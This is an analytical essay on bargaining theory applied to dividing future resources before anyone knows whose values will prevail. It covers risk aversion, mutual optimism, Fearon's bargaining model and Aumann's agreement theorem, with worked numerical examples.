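# Disagreement about whose values will prevail as an obstacle to dividing the future in advance

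## What would it mean to divide the future before anyone knows whose values will prevail?

Groups of people with different ideas of what is good sometimes disagree about resources that nobody controls yet, such as most of the sun's energy or, in the long run, other planets and stars. They can compete until one group is strong enough to decide alone, or they can agree on a division in advance, while each still has some chance of winning and some chance of ending up with almost nothing.

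A value system is a set of views about what makes one outcome better than another. Examples include classical utilitarianism, which counts only happiness and suffering, and the belief that wild ecosystems deserve to survive for their own sake. A party is anyone who bargains on behalf of a value system, such as a state, movement, company or coalition. A party prevails if it ends up controlling the future's resources. The contest is the competition between the parties if they make no deal, in which the winner takes all or nearly all of those resources. An ex ante division is an agreement on shares of future resources that the parties make before they know who would prevail without it.

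The appeal of such an agreement is much like that of insurance, a comparison drawn in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract as long as lightning has not struck the house. Once it has struck, there is nothing left for them to trade. (AGI, in the title, stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.)

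### Why rivals might prefer a division

The essayist Tomasik made an early statement of the case in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013). He imagines two movements, deep ecologists and animal welfarists, racing to build the first AGI. The winner could impose its values on the whole reachable universe. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so if their chances are even, the contest has an expected value of 50 for each.

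Now suppose that the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals and to choose the ones that matter least to the ecologists, such as insects on which no larger animal depends. They would also keep some members of every species and add lifelike robots or simulations in which nothing suffers. Both sides might find this arrangement about 60% as good as victory. Each would then have 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50. The numbers are invented, but the reason both sides gain is general. They do not want exactly opposite things, so each can give up what it values little and the other values more.

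Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a larger version of the same trade. One group, with common-sense moral views, would be content with a flourishing Milky Way. A smaller group of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, takes all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups get a future close to the best they can imagine.

How much each side gets depends on its strength. On Tomasik's scale, a party with probability *p* of winning can expect 100*p* from the contest, so it will refuse any compromise worth less to it. With odds of 80 to 20, the ecologists need at least 80 and the welfarists at least 20. Tomasik then applies the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that selects the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they could expect from the contest. For one plausible curve of possible compromises, it gives the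 ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The figures can total more than 100 because each side measures the outcome on its own scale. He concedes that such bargains depend on power rather than on most people's intuitions about fairness. That includes power a side may gain later. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small now but could grow a good deal, so he does not want it to accept a small share early.

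A deal does not always leave the parties better off. Suppose one party wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, and the first is twice as powerful, giving it a two-thirds chance of winning everything and the second a one-third chance. If both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result of a gamble, guaranteed shares of two thirds and one third are worth exactly as much to them as the contest. Tomasik also describes an agent for whom a deal is worse than the contest. If the agent values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size, half of the matter in the universe yields only a quarter of the possible value, while an even chance of getting all of it yields half on average. He thinks such agents are rare and most people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Someone who mainly wants one immortal copy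 of herself needs only a tiny part of the universe, so a deal that secures it is worth far more to her than a small chance of owning everything.

### Prevailing and being vindicated

A party can win control of the future with mistaken values or lose with the right ones, so prevailing is different from being vindicated, which means being proved right by moral reflection. Forethought gives an example of a deal about each. In the deal about who prevails, the United States and China might agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise take control. In the deal about vindication, Adam might promise to pay Annie if extensive reflection by AI systems concludes that moral realism is roughly correct, and Annie might promise to pay Adam if it does not. (Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks.) Either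 payment could come due in a world that neither Adam nor Annie controls.

Some people think that, with enough time and good enough advice, whoever holds power would find the correct moral view and act on it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future in this way. If they are right, it matters much less who prevails, and there is less to gain from dividing the future in advance.

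Forethought rejects the idea that people's values will converge. If there are moral facts, they may be so remote from what people want that those in power will ignore them or prefer not to learn them. If there are none, people who start from different values and reflect in different ways have no particular reason to reach the same conclusions. Past agreement is weak evidence of convergence, since some of it came from pressure. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US federal government, after its president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A moral realist who expects the moral truth to be attractive will not accept the claim that people may ignore or avoid it. But the case for bargaining requires only that convergence is uncertain, and it clearly is.

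The share a party should accept in a bargain depends on its chance of prevailing. A movement can be certain that its values are correct and still do well to settle for a modest share if it thinks it has only a one in ten chance of winning. In practice, a party's confidence in its values may affect how it estimates its chances, because a party that expects the truth to win out has a reason to rate its own chances highly.

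### Two powers with even odds

The 2026 essay from Forethought gives a numerical example. In the example, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can take control of nearly everything. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will fall to 1. Both powers put the chance of an American victory at one half. Both value resources by their base-10 logarithm, so every tenfold increase, such as from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000, is worth the same.

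On this scale, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and 1 unit has a value of 0. An even chance of each has an expected value of 2, which is the logarithm of 100. Each power is therefore indifferent between the contest and a guaranteed 100 units. This guaranteed amount is the contest's certainty equivalent, and it is a fiftieth of the 5,000 units that each power would receive from an equal split. Together the two powers need 200 units to be as well off as in the contest. The other 9,800 are surplus, which they can divide by negotiation.

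A party's reservation share is the smallest guaranteed share that it would accept instead of the contest. Slantchev and Tarar make this point about states, which require at least as much from a peaceful negotiation as they expect to gain by fighting. In this example, each power's reservation share is 100 units out of 10,000, or 1%. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every party prefers to the contest. Here it runs from 1% to 99%, so the even odds leave almost all of the division to negotiation. If the reservation shares added up to more than the whole, the range would be empty.

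For other odds, a power with probability *p* of winning has a certainty equivalent of 10^(4*p*), and its rival has one of 10^(4(1 − *p*)). Subtracting both from 10,000 gives the surplus. The table combines Forethought's surplus figures with certainty equivalents calculated from these formulas.

| Agreed chance that the stronger power wins | Least the stronger would accept (units) | Least the weaker would accept (units) | Surplus (units) | Surplus as share of the whole |
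|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

The surplus falls slowly at first. A power that everyone expects to win nine times out of ten would still accept about 40% of the resources, and an equal split remains acceptable to both sides as long as neither side's chance exceeds about 92%. Some acceptable division exists at any odds short of certainty, though at 99% it leaves the stronger power with at least 91% of everything. (The way the surplus falls is also the basis for Forethought's view that the powers should settle early.)

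A reservation share of 40% for a party with a 90% chance of victory is consistent with Tomasik's rule that a party needs at least 100*p*, because his rule measures value rather than the resources shown in the table. With logarithmic values, 3,981 units give a party 90% of the value of victory, and 100 units give it half.

The large surplus also depends on the logarithm. If the powers valued resources by their square root, a milder form of risk aversion, the certainty equivalent at even odds would rise to about 2,550 units each and the surplus would fall to about 4,900. If they were risk-neutral, each would want about 5,000 and there would be no surplus. Which assumption fits the parties that would bargain over the far future is hard to say. States and their leaders may well care mostly about securing a sufficient share. However, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that very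 rich decision-makers would spend most of their resources on whatever loses value to them most slowly as they get more of it, and under some value systems, twice the resources are twice as good. For such parties, the logarithmic case overstates the gain from sharing risk.

They could still gain by avoiding the cost of the contest, which the example leaves out. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) supposes that two people are bargaining over $100 and that either can fight for all of it. Fighting would cost each of them $20, and each would have an even chance of winning. Since fighting is worth $30 to each on average, both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, even if they are risk-neutral. More generally, a risk-neutral party with a probability *p* of winning and a cost *c* of fighting, both as fractions of the whole, has a reservation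 share of *p* − *c*. A race or war that destroyed much of what the parties were competing for would therefore widen the bargaining range.

### The assumption of agreed odds

In all these examples, both sides agree on each side's chances of prevailing. Forethought makes this assumption openly, saying of its proposed deals, "None of these deals depends on disagreement over the odds of outcomes." They differ in this way from ordinary bets, which people make because they disagree about the odds. A power-sharing deal is attractive to two risk-averse parties who agree on the odds, but that does not mean it would survive if they disagreed.

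Tomasik raises this difficulty when he asks why compromise is not more common. Two bull seals that seem evenly matched could split a harem of 100 cows equally and avoid the injuries of a fight. He tentatively suggests, among other explanations, that the two sides may estimate their chances of winning differently and so fail to agree on a split, and that each may have an incentive to deceive the other about its ability.

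If the parties agree on the odds, their estimates of their own chances of prevailing add up to 100%. Under mutual optimism, those estimates add up to more than 100%, as when the United States and China each give themselves a 70% chance. *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (Fey and Ramsay 2016) compares four definitions of the term, including this one. Each party's estimate can be reasonable on its own, and *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) points out that the parties need not both think they are more likely to win than lose. Estimates of 80% and 30% are enough. Since a higher estimate of its own chances raises a party's reservation share, mutual optimism shrinks the bargaining range and, as Fearon notes, can eliminate it.

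The parties may disagree because they have different priors, the probabilities they start from before receiving any evidence. They may also start from the same prior but disagree because each has private information about who would prevail, such as the quality of its own troops.

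## How much mutual optimism does it take to leave no acceptable division?

Two parties can both be too confident of victory and still find a division that each prefers to the contest. Let *p* be one party's estimate of its own chance of prevailing, and *q* the other party's estimate of its own chance. The parties are mutually optimistic when *p* + *q* is more than 1. The deals considered here are fixed splits, meaning that the shares don't depend on later events, as they would in a contingent split.

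The models below come from Fearon and Forethought. Neither calculates how much mutual optimism it takes to rule out a deal, so the thresholds and most of the other figures are this report's calculations from their models.

### Linear values and the cost of the contest

Suppose first that both parties value resources linearly, so that half of the resources are worth half as much as all of them. Give the whole a value of 1 and nothing a value of 0, and let the contest cost the party *a* and its rival *b* on the same scale. The party then expects *p* − *a* from the contest and will accept any share *x* that is at least that large. Its rival would receive 1 − *x* and needs at least *q* − *b*, so *x* can be no more than 1 − *q* + *b*. Some value of *x* meets both requirements only if *p* − *a* is no greater than 1 − *q* + *b*, which rearranges to:

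*p* + *q* ≤ 1 + *a* + *b*

An acceptable division exists only if the two parties' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1 plus the combined cost of the contest. When the parties agree on the odds, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, as in Fearon's original model, so its width is *a* + *b*. Each percentage point by which the sum of the estimates exceeds 1 narrows that range by one percentage point.

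If each party gives itself a 70% chance of winning and the contest would harm each as much as losing a 10% share, each needs a share of at least 60%. Those shares add up to 120%, so no division is acceptable to both. If the contest would harm each as much as losing a 20% share, each needs at least 50%, so only an equal split is acceptable, and both would consider it no better than the contest.

Fearon gives an extreme version of his $100 example, in which fighting still costs each person $20 but both are sure they would win. Each will then accept no less than $80, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both. He compares this to lawsuits, where early studies in law and economics attributed costly trials to the two sides' different expectations of the verdict.

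Estimates that add up to more than 1 cannot both be right, so Fearon argues that rational states should know that some division would leave both better off at the true odds, whatever those are. But they can know this without knowing which division it is, and a party that trusts its own estimate will still reject any division worth less to it than the contest.

This model measures the cost of war relative to the stakes. When two states have little to gain from defeating each other, Fearon treats the cost as large, even if neither expects much damage. When parties compete over the far future, the stakes are so large that even enormous damage can count as a small cost. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) puts the number of galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could affect at 20 billion. For a party that values every galaxy equally, a war that ruined the Milky Way but left the winner free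 to settle the other galaxies would destroy one 20-billionth of the prize. With costs that small, even very slight mutual optimism could leave no division that both sides prefer to war.

A contest that might destroy the prize itself would leave more divisions acceptable to both sides. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes how developers racing to build the first superintelligence might spend less on safety research and refuse to delay for tests of their control methods, which would raise the risk of a catastrophe as bad as human extinction.

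Let *d* be the chance that the contest leaves nothing for anyone, and let *p* and *q* now be each side's estimate of its own chance of winning if that does not happen. A deal that removes the danger is possible if (*p* + *q*)(1 − *d*) is at most 1. If two linear parties each expect to win with a probability of 70%, they would both need to put *d* at about 29% or more. If each gave itself 55%, about 9% would be enough. These thresholds assume that both parties believe in the danger. If one of the parties at 70% thinks the race is perfectly safe, the other must put *d* at about 57% or more before it will accept the remaining 30%.

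### Values with diminishing returns

Many parties would value the first tenth of the resources more than the last tenth, so their reservation shares can be much smaller than their estimated chances of winning. The next calculations leave out any losses the contest itself would cause, to isolate the effect of the parties' values.

Suppose a party values resources by their square root, would get nothing if it lost, and gives itself a probability *p* of winning. The contest is then worth *p* to it, and a share *x* is worth √*x*, so the smallest share it will accept is *p*². If the other party has the same values and gives itself a probability *q* of winning, a deal requires that *p*² + *q*² be at most 1. If each party gives itself a 70% chance, each needs 49%, which leaves 2% to bargain over. At 71%, each needs slightly more than half, so no division is acceptable to both. Two parties that value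 resources linearly and give themselves a 70% chance each could agree only if the contest itself reduced each one's expected share by a fifth of the total.

For parties with diminishing returns, the sum of the estimates no longer determines whether a deal is possible. If both parties put their chance of winning at 65%, their reservation shares add up to about 85%, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. Estimates of 95% and 35% also add up to 130%, but the reservation shares then add up to 102.5%, so no division is acceptable to both. A party's demand rises faster the more confident it already is, so one party that is nearly sure of winning can be a bigger obstacle to a deal than two that are moderately overconfident.

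The logarithmic values in Forethought's example of the United States and China allow much more disagreement. The winner controls 10,000 units and the loser keeps 1, so a party that gives itself a chance *p* of winning has a reservation share of 10^(4*p*) units. If each power gives itself a 90% chance, each needs about 3,981 units, and about 2,038 are left over. If they had agreed that one of them had a 90% chance, the surplus would have been 6,016, so the disagreement removes about two thirds of the gain but does not prevent a deal. The surplus falls to zero when each party needs exactly 5,000 units, at an estimate of about 92.5% each. At 95%, each needs about 6,310 units, and their combined needs of over 12,600 exceed the 10,000 available.

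Even a party that is almost certain of victory can leave something for an optimistic rival. A party that puts its chance of winning at 99% needs 9,120 units, and its rival could accept the remaining 880 if it put its own chance at about 73.6% or less. A party that puts its chance at 99.9% would leave only 92 units, which its rival could accept if it put its own chance at about 49% or less, and a party that was completely certain would want everything.

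That last result depends on the contest being harmless. If the contest had an 8% chance of leaving each party with a single unit, two parties with logarithmic values could each be certain of winning otherwise and still agree on a division, because each would need only about 4,786 units. For two equally confident parties with square-root values to agree, the chance of disaster would have to be just over 29%, and for two with linear values it would have to be 50%.

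### When the parties value resources differently

Parties with rival values may also value resources differently. If a linear party and a logarithmic one bargain over the 10,000 units, and each gives itself a 70% chance of prevailing, the linear party needs about 7,000 units and the logarithmic party about 631. Both would accept any division that gives the linear party between 70% and about 94%. The logarithmic party's estimate of its own chances could rise to about 87% before it needed more than the 3,000 units that the linear party would leave.

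The table compares this pair with pairs whose values match. The loser keeps nothing in the square-root case and 1 unit in the others, and the contest uses up no resources.

| How the two parties value resources | Combined demands if each gives itself 70% | Highest estimate that both can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Both linear | 140% of the whole | 50% |
| Both by square root | 98% | 70.7% |
| One linear, one logarithmic | 76% | 81.6% |
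| Both logarithmic | 13% | 92.5% |

The same degree of mutual optimism may leave two parties with no acceptable division or with almost every division acceptable, depending on how much each would mind losing. Evidence that both sides overestimate their chances is therefore not enough to show that a deal will fail.

The deal open to the mixed pair favors the linear party, because the logarithmic party would give up a lot to avoid ruin. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which Tomasik applies to his ecologists and animal welfarists, the logarithmic party would get about 1,570 units, or 16%. It would get more if it could convince the other party that it was linear, and Fearon treats this kind of incentive to misrepresent oneself as a separate cause of war.

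### What the loser keeps

The logarithmic parties accept small shares because defeat would leave them with almost nothing. On their scale, falling from 100 units to 1 is as bad as falling from 10,000 to 100. If the loser would keep 100 units, defeat has a value of 2 instead of 0, the contest is worth 2 + 2*p*, and the reservation share rises to 10^(2 + 2*p*) units. Two powers that each give themselves a 90% chance then need 6,310 units each, up from 3,981, so no division satisfies both. The highest chance that both can give themselves and still have an acceptable division falls from about 92.5% to about 85%. If the loser would keep 1,000 units and the winner would take the other 9,000, the limit falls to about 73%.

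If the winner could be relied on to leave its rival a homeland, defeat would therefore be less terrible and an advance division harder to reach. Parties may be least willing to settle when they think defeat would be tolerable. This does not make mercy undesirable, since it leaves the losing side much better off.

Linear parties respond differently. Suppose that the loser keeps a fraction *f* of the whole and the winner gets the rest. The parties are then competing for only 1 − 2*f* of it, and a deal is possible if (*p* + *q* − 1)(1 − 2*f*) is at most *a* + *b*. If the contest has no cost, any mutual optimism still prevents a deal, regardless of *f*. If it has a cost, a larger *f* makes a deal easier to reach, because the same cost is larger relative to what is at stake. The two parties that each expected a 70% chance of winning, and faced costs of 0.1 each, could not agree when the winner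 took everything. If the loser were sure to keep a quarter, the equal split would become just acceptable.

### Resources that cannot be shared

These calculations all assume that the parties can divide the resources as finely as they like. Fearon makes the same assumption and thinks it is usually reasonable, because states can pay each other or link one issue to another. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. But the Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and no one seriously proposed alternating between the candidates.

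Fearon suggests that parties could settle such cases by lottery, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. But a lottery removes the advantage of diminishing returns, because it offers the same two outcomes as the contest, everything or nothing. A party will accept it only if it gives at least as good a chance as the party expects from fighting, after allowing for costs. The condition is again that *p* + *q* be at most 1 + *a* + *b*, whether the parties' values are linear, logarithmic or anything in between. Two logarithmic parties that each give themselves a 70% chance could easily share 10,000 units, but if the contest had no costs, no lottery for the whole would be acceptable to both.

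Galaxies are fairly easy to divide, but the future of Earth is harder, and some groups may care more about it than about anything far away. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists this kind of preference as a reason for trade, because a group that cares about the solar system can give up distant galaxies to a group that doesn't mind where its resources are. If both groups care mainly about Earth, they are closer to the position of the two princes.

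### Which moral views are close to linear?

A party's reservation share depends on how much it values additional resources at the scale being divided. Forethought gives risk-neutral total utilitarianism as an example of an unbounded view, one with no upper limit on how good the world can be, because more happy people always make it better. If each additional batch of resources can support as many happy people as the last, the view is also linear. Forethought calculates that, on linear views, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, assuming that the other galaxies would not otherwise be put to extremely good use.

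A party with linear values can be very hard to persuade to settle. With a 0.001% chance of winning everything, it would want about 200,000 galaxies to give up the contest. Forethought uses the same probability in a thought experiment, where the choice is between a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, and a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system. On linear views, the gamble is far better. Forethought grants that this can seem fanatical and counts it as a reason to take seriously bounded views, on which value has an upper limit.

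The holder of a bounded view can still be hard to satisfy. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, whatever happens in our part of it adds little to an enormous total. Over such a small range, the value the holder places on extra resources is almost linear. The logarithmic power from Forethought's other example can illustrate this. If it also counts a million units of resources elsewhere that neither side can affect, its reservation share at an estimate of 70% rises from about 631 units to about 6,990, almost as much as a linear party would want.

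The parties that can settle for little are those whose values put a low limit on the difference that humanity itself can make. If a party could get everything it wanted from the Milky Way, it would never need more than that, however sure it was of winning. It could make a deal with a linear party that was 99.9% sure of winning, since the 0.1% that the linear party would give up amounts to 20 million galaxies. Two parties could therefore both be almost certain of prevailing and still have an acceptable division. For this reason, Forethought recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to easily satisfied views. It also thinks that views with this kind of limit face serious theoretical problems, but a bargain depends on what the parties actually value, even if those values are hard to defend.

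A small share is enough only if the party does not mind what happens to the rest. Forethought describes views that add up good and bad things separately and place a limit on each total. On one such view, bad things that filled as much space as a single star system would rule out a mostly great future, even if every other star were put to excellent use. A party with values like these would need promises about how its rival would use the remaining galaxies. The formulas above leave this out because they assume that each party cares only about the size of its own share.

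Self-interested people might not make modest demands either. Most people's selfish wants have quickly diminishing returns, but Forethought points out that someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. Others might want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rival has. If two parties each insist on having more than the other, no division is acceptable to both, even if they agree on the odds.

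## Can two rational parties both expect to prevail and know that they disagree?

Mutual optimism can leave two parties with no acceptable division, but rational parties may not be able to stay mutually optimistic once they know about it, because each party's confidence is evidence for the other. If Blue has its own spies and engineers and gives itself a 70% chance of prevailing, Red has some reason to think that Blue has strengths that Red has missed. Blue can reason the same way about Red.

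In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considers two people with a common prior, meaning that they start with the same probabilities. Each then learns different things and arrives at a posterior, the probability they give an event after taking their evidence into account. Aumann proved that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because both people must know both posteriors, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

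### An example with four scenarios

The following example takes its numbers from Aumann and adds two rivals, Red and Blue. Both initially consider four scenarios, A, B, C and D, equally likely. Red would prevail in A and D, and Blue in B and C. Each party then receives private information, which economists represent with an information partition. The partition sorts the scenarios into groups, and the party learns which group contains the true scenario but cannot tell the scenarios in that group apart. Red learns whether the true scenario is in {A, B} or {C, D}. Blue learns only whether it is D.

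| True scenario | Who would prevail | What Red cannot rule out | Red's estimate that Red prevails | What Blue cannot rule out | Blue's estimate that Red prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | A, B | 1/2 | A, B, C | 1/3 |
| B | Blue | A, B | 1/2 | A, B, C | 1/3 |
| C | Blue | C, D | 1/2 | A, B, C | 1/3 |
| D | Red | C, D | 1/2 | D | 1 |

Suppose that A is true. Red gives itself a 50% chance of prevailing. Blue thinks Red would prevail in one of three scenarios, so it gives itself a chance of about 67%. These estimates add up to about 117%, although both parties have reasoned perfectly. Each also knows the other's estimate. Red knows that the scenario is A or B, and Blue's estimate is the same in both. Blue knows that Red's estimate is 50% in every scenario.

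The estimates are still not common knowledge. Blue cannot rule out C, and in C Red could not rule out D, where Blue would be certain that Red would win. Blue therefore does not know whether Red knows Blue's estimate, which is enough for the disagreement to persist.

The proof of the theorem uses the same chain of possibilities. The chain starts with the true scenario, adds every scenario that either party cannot rule out, then every scenario that either party could not rule out in one of those, and so on until there is nothing to add. Something is common knowledge if it holds throughout the resulting set. If it is common knowledge that Red puts its own victory at 70%, then Red's estimate is 70% in each of its groups in the set, so Red must win in 70% of the whole set, weighted by the prior. If it were also common knowledge that Blue puts Red's victory at 40%, Red would have to win in 40%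 of the same set under the same prior, which contradicts the 70%.

In the example, the chain includes all four scenarios, and Red wins in half of them. Blue's estimate is 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so it also averages 1/2. Blue's estimate can differ from Red's only because it varies across the four scenarios, which means it is not common knowledge. Aumann called the result mathematically trivial and said he published it "with some diffidence".

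### Exchanging estimates

Now suppose Blue announces its estimate of one third and Red believes it. The announcement rules out D. Both parties had already ruled it out, but Blue now knows that Red has too. If C were true, Red would have only C left, and its estimate would drop to zero. When Red repeats its estimate of one half, Blue can therefore rule out C. That leaves A and B, so Blue's estimate also becomes one half.

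Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that this kind of exchange always ends in agreement. Fey and Ramsay (2005) note in *The Common Priors Assumption* that it takes a finite number of steps if there are finitely many possible scenarios.

Aumann illustrates the process with a coin of unknown bias. Two people begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other sees tails and puts it at one third. When they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, an estimate of two thirds could come from one head in one toss or from three heads in four. They may then need several rounds, but they will still end with equal estimates. Similarly, a power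 that gives itself a 70% chance of winning might be relying on one informant or on ten years of weapons tests.

The parties can agree on the odds without sharing everything they know. Suppose that Red will prevail if the two sides' secret weapons programs both succeed or both fail, that Blue will prevail if only one succeeds, and that each program independently has an even chance of success. After seeing how its own program turned out, each party still puts Red's chance at one half. This can be common knowledge even though the two parties together know enough to work out who would win. Their agreement is also enough for a bargain if both are risk-averse, since their estimates of their own chances add up to 100%.

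### Why private information is no reason to bet

Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem, also from 1982, extends the argument to trades. *Events Concerning Knowledge* describes it as a corollary of Aumann's result. In Fey and Ramsay's summary, two people cannot have common knowledge that both will gain from trading a risky asset. The theorem assumes that they have a common prior and no reason to trade other than their private information.

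Suppose Blue considers selling Red a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if Red prevails. In scenario A, the ticket is worth $50 by Red's estimate and about $33 by Blue's, so both appear to gain. But Blue should consider when Red would accept. Blue would never make the offer in D, where it would be sure to lose $60. In C, Red could therefore infer from the offer that D was false, so it would know it was going to lose and would decline. Red accepts only in A or B, where the ticket is worth $50 on average. A rational Blue will realize that $40 is too little and will not make the offer.

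The theorem does not rule out trades that spread risk or avoid a costly contest, so the parties could still agree to a division in advance. The contest is closer to a bet that loses money on average, at least when two parties value resources linearly and reject every division because both expect to win. Fey and Ramsay use this similarity in a theorem about war.

### What open disagreement implies

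Who will prevail is a matter of fact, so Aumann's theorem applies even to parties with completely different values. If Red and Blue each openly and persistently put their own chance at 70%, then they must have started from different priors, their real estimates must not be common knowledge, or at least one of them must be reasoning badly.

Public statements are not enough for common knowledge. Aumann says people can create it by telling each other their posteriors if they trust each other, but rivals usually do not. A party that seems stronger can demand a larger share, so Blue may dismiss Red's claim of a 70% chance of prevailing as a bargaining tactic. Two parties that both believe the odds are even might each claim 70%. They would then only appear to disagree, but this could still prevent a deal.

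If the parties have different priors, trust does not solve the problem. Suppose that neither has any private information, and that Red initially gives itself a 70% chance of winning while Blue gives Red 30%. They would learn nothing by exchanging these numbers. Shared evidence would reduce the disagreement, but slowly. Evidence four times as likely if Red is going to win as if Blue is would raise Red's estimate of its own chance to about 90%. Blue would then give Red about 63% and itself about 37%, so the parties' estimates of their own chances would add up to 127%, down from 140%. Even if the evidence were 100 times as likely, the total would be almost 102%. In a contest that happens only once, evidence that strong may not exist until the contest is nearly over.

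### Must rational people have the same prior?

Aumann took the case for common priors from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. But Aumann wrote that his own theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly about probabilities. He did not consider this conclusive, since people can respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic bias.

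Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. In the statistician Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, both are derived from a single decision-maker's choices. The theory gives no more reason to expect two rational people to have the same prior than to like the same food.

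Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questions what the common prior represents. If the model describes only what people believe now, about the world and about each other, then the earlier stage at which they shared a prior is a mathematical device, and Gul thinks assumptions about what people believed at that stage are meaningless. The alternative is to treat the earlier stage as real, which he considers distinctively non-Bayesian. The objection seems especially strong for states and movements, since the United States and China, for example, have never had the same information.

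Aumann's reply, published the same year, counts more of the differences between people as differences in information. Fey and Ramsay use it to argue that if two rational people see the world differently because of their education, culture and experience, those influences count as evidence each has received, and the prior is what they would believe without them. This makes the assumption of a common prior easier to defend but harder to apply, because someone with no education, culture or experience might have no opinion about which superpower will win.

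Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, try to avoid the imaginary earlier stage by defining a common prior in terms of people's present beliefs. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* connects the idea with betting, so that people lack a common prior when some bet looks good to every side. On this reading, Red and Blue have a common prior if no such bet between them exists today, even if they were never in the same position. The definition answers Gul's complaint about meaning but gives no reason to think that real parties satisfy it.

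Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, offers a reason based on what people believe about how they got their priors, which does not depend on Harsanyi's principle. Suppose a woman has inherited a gene for optimism and her sister has not. Hanson thinks it might be irrational for her to stay more optimistic than her sister if she accepts that chance decided which of them got the gene.

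To make this precise, he introduces pre-priors, which represent what a person would believe while still uncertain which priors everyone was going to get. If *q* is a person's pre-prior, *p*₁ her own prior and *p*₂ someone else's, he requires that

*q*(*E* | *p*₁, *p*₂) = *p*₁(*E*)

for any event *E*. In words, her prior must be what she would believe if she started from her pre-prior and then learned which priors she and the other person had.

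Suppose Red's leader has a prior of 70% for a Red victory and Blue's leader has a prior of 30%. Under Hanson's condition, Red's leader must think that Red has a 70% chance given that the priors turned out this way, and a 30% chance given that the two leaders had received each other's priors. But if he thinks chance assigned the priors, swapping them should make no difference to which country is stronger, so the two probabilities should be equal. He can keep his 70% only if he believes that he would not have been this optimistic about Red unless Red really was more likely to win. He must also believe that the prior of Blue's leader has no such connection with the truth, except to the extent that it varies with his own.

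Hanson finds this hard to reconcile with scientific findings on individual differences. Genetic inheritance treats siblings symmetrically, and children who copy the adults around them are not known to choose adults who are right more often than other children do. The argument counts especially against patriotic optimism. If a citizen of Red would have been just as confident in Blue had he grown up there, he cannot treat his confidence as evidence of Red's strength.

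The argument does not prove that everyone must have the same prior, because people can have different pre-priors and may disagree about where their priors came from. One can also reject Hanson's condition, because reasoning has to start somewhere and requiring a prior to agree with an earlier one only moves the starting point back. Still, anyone who accepts that an accident of birth gave them their prior needs to explain why they trust it more than their rival's.

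### The dispute in the study of war

Political scientists have had a similar argument. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, combine bargaining with a model of war as a random walk, in which the balance moves step by step toward one side or the other. One basic cause of war in the model is that the two nations have different priors about who would prevail if they fought to a decisive end. In the model, a dispute is less likely to lead to fighting if the previous war was long than if it was short, and any fighting is likely to be shorter the longer and costlier the previous war was. Both results make sense if nations with different priors learn from battles what they could not learn from each other's claims.

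In a 2005 comment, Fey and Ramsay object that different priors do not explain much. If nations fight because they started with different beliefs, and nothing accounts for those beliefs, the explanation is hardly better than saying that "nations fight wars because they like to". They also think Smith and Stam did not need to give up the common prior, because nations that share one can still react differently to the same event.

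In their example, two countries, A and B, watch a new weapon in someone else's war. Both know how that war went, but they have different advisers and military histories. There are six equally likely scenarios, and A would win a war against B in two of them. Given what each knows, A puts its chance of winning at one half and B puts its own at two thirds. Both then learn that one of the scenarios is false. A becomes certain that it would win, while B now gives itself one half. This news raises the sum of their estimates from 117% to 150%, even though they started from the same prior and made no mistakes. The disagreement would disappear if A could credibly announce that it was certain, because B could then rule out the scenario in which A loses.

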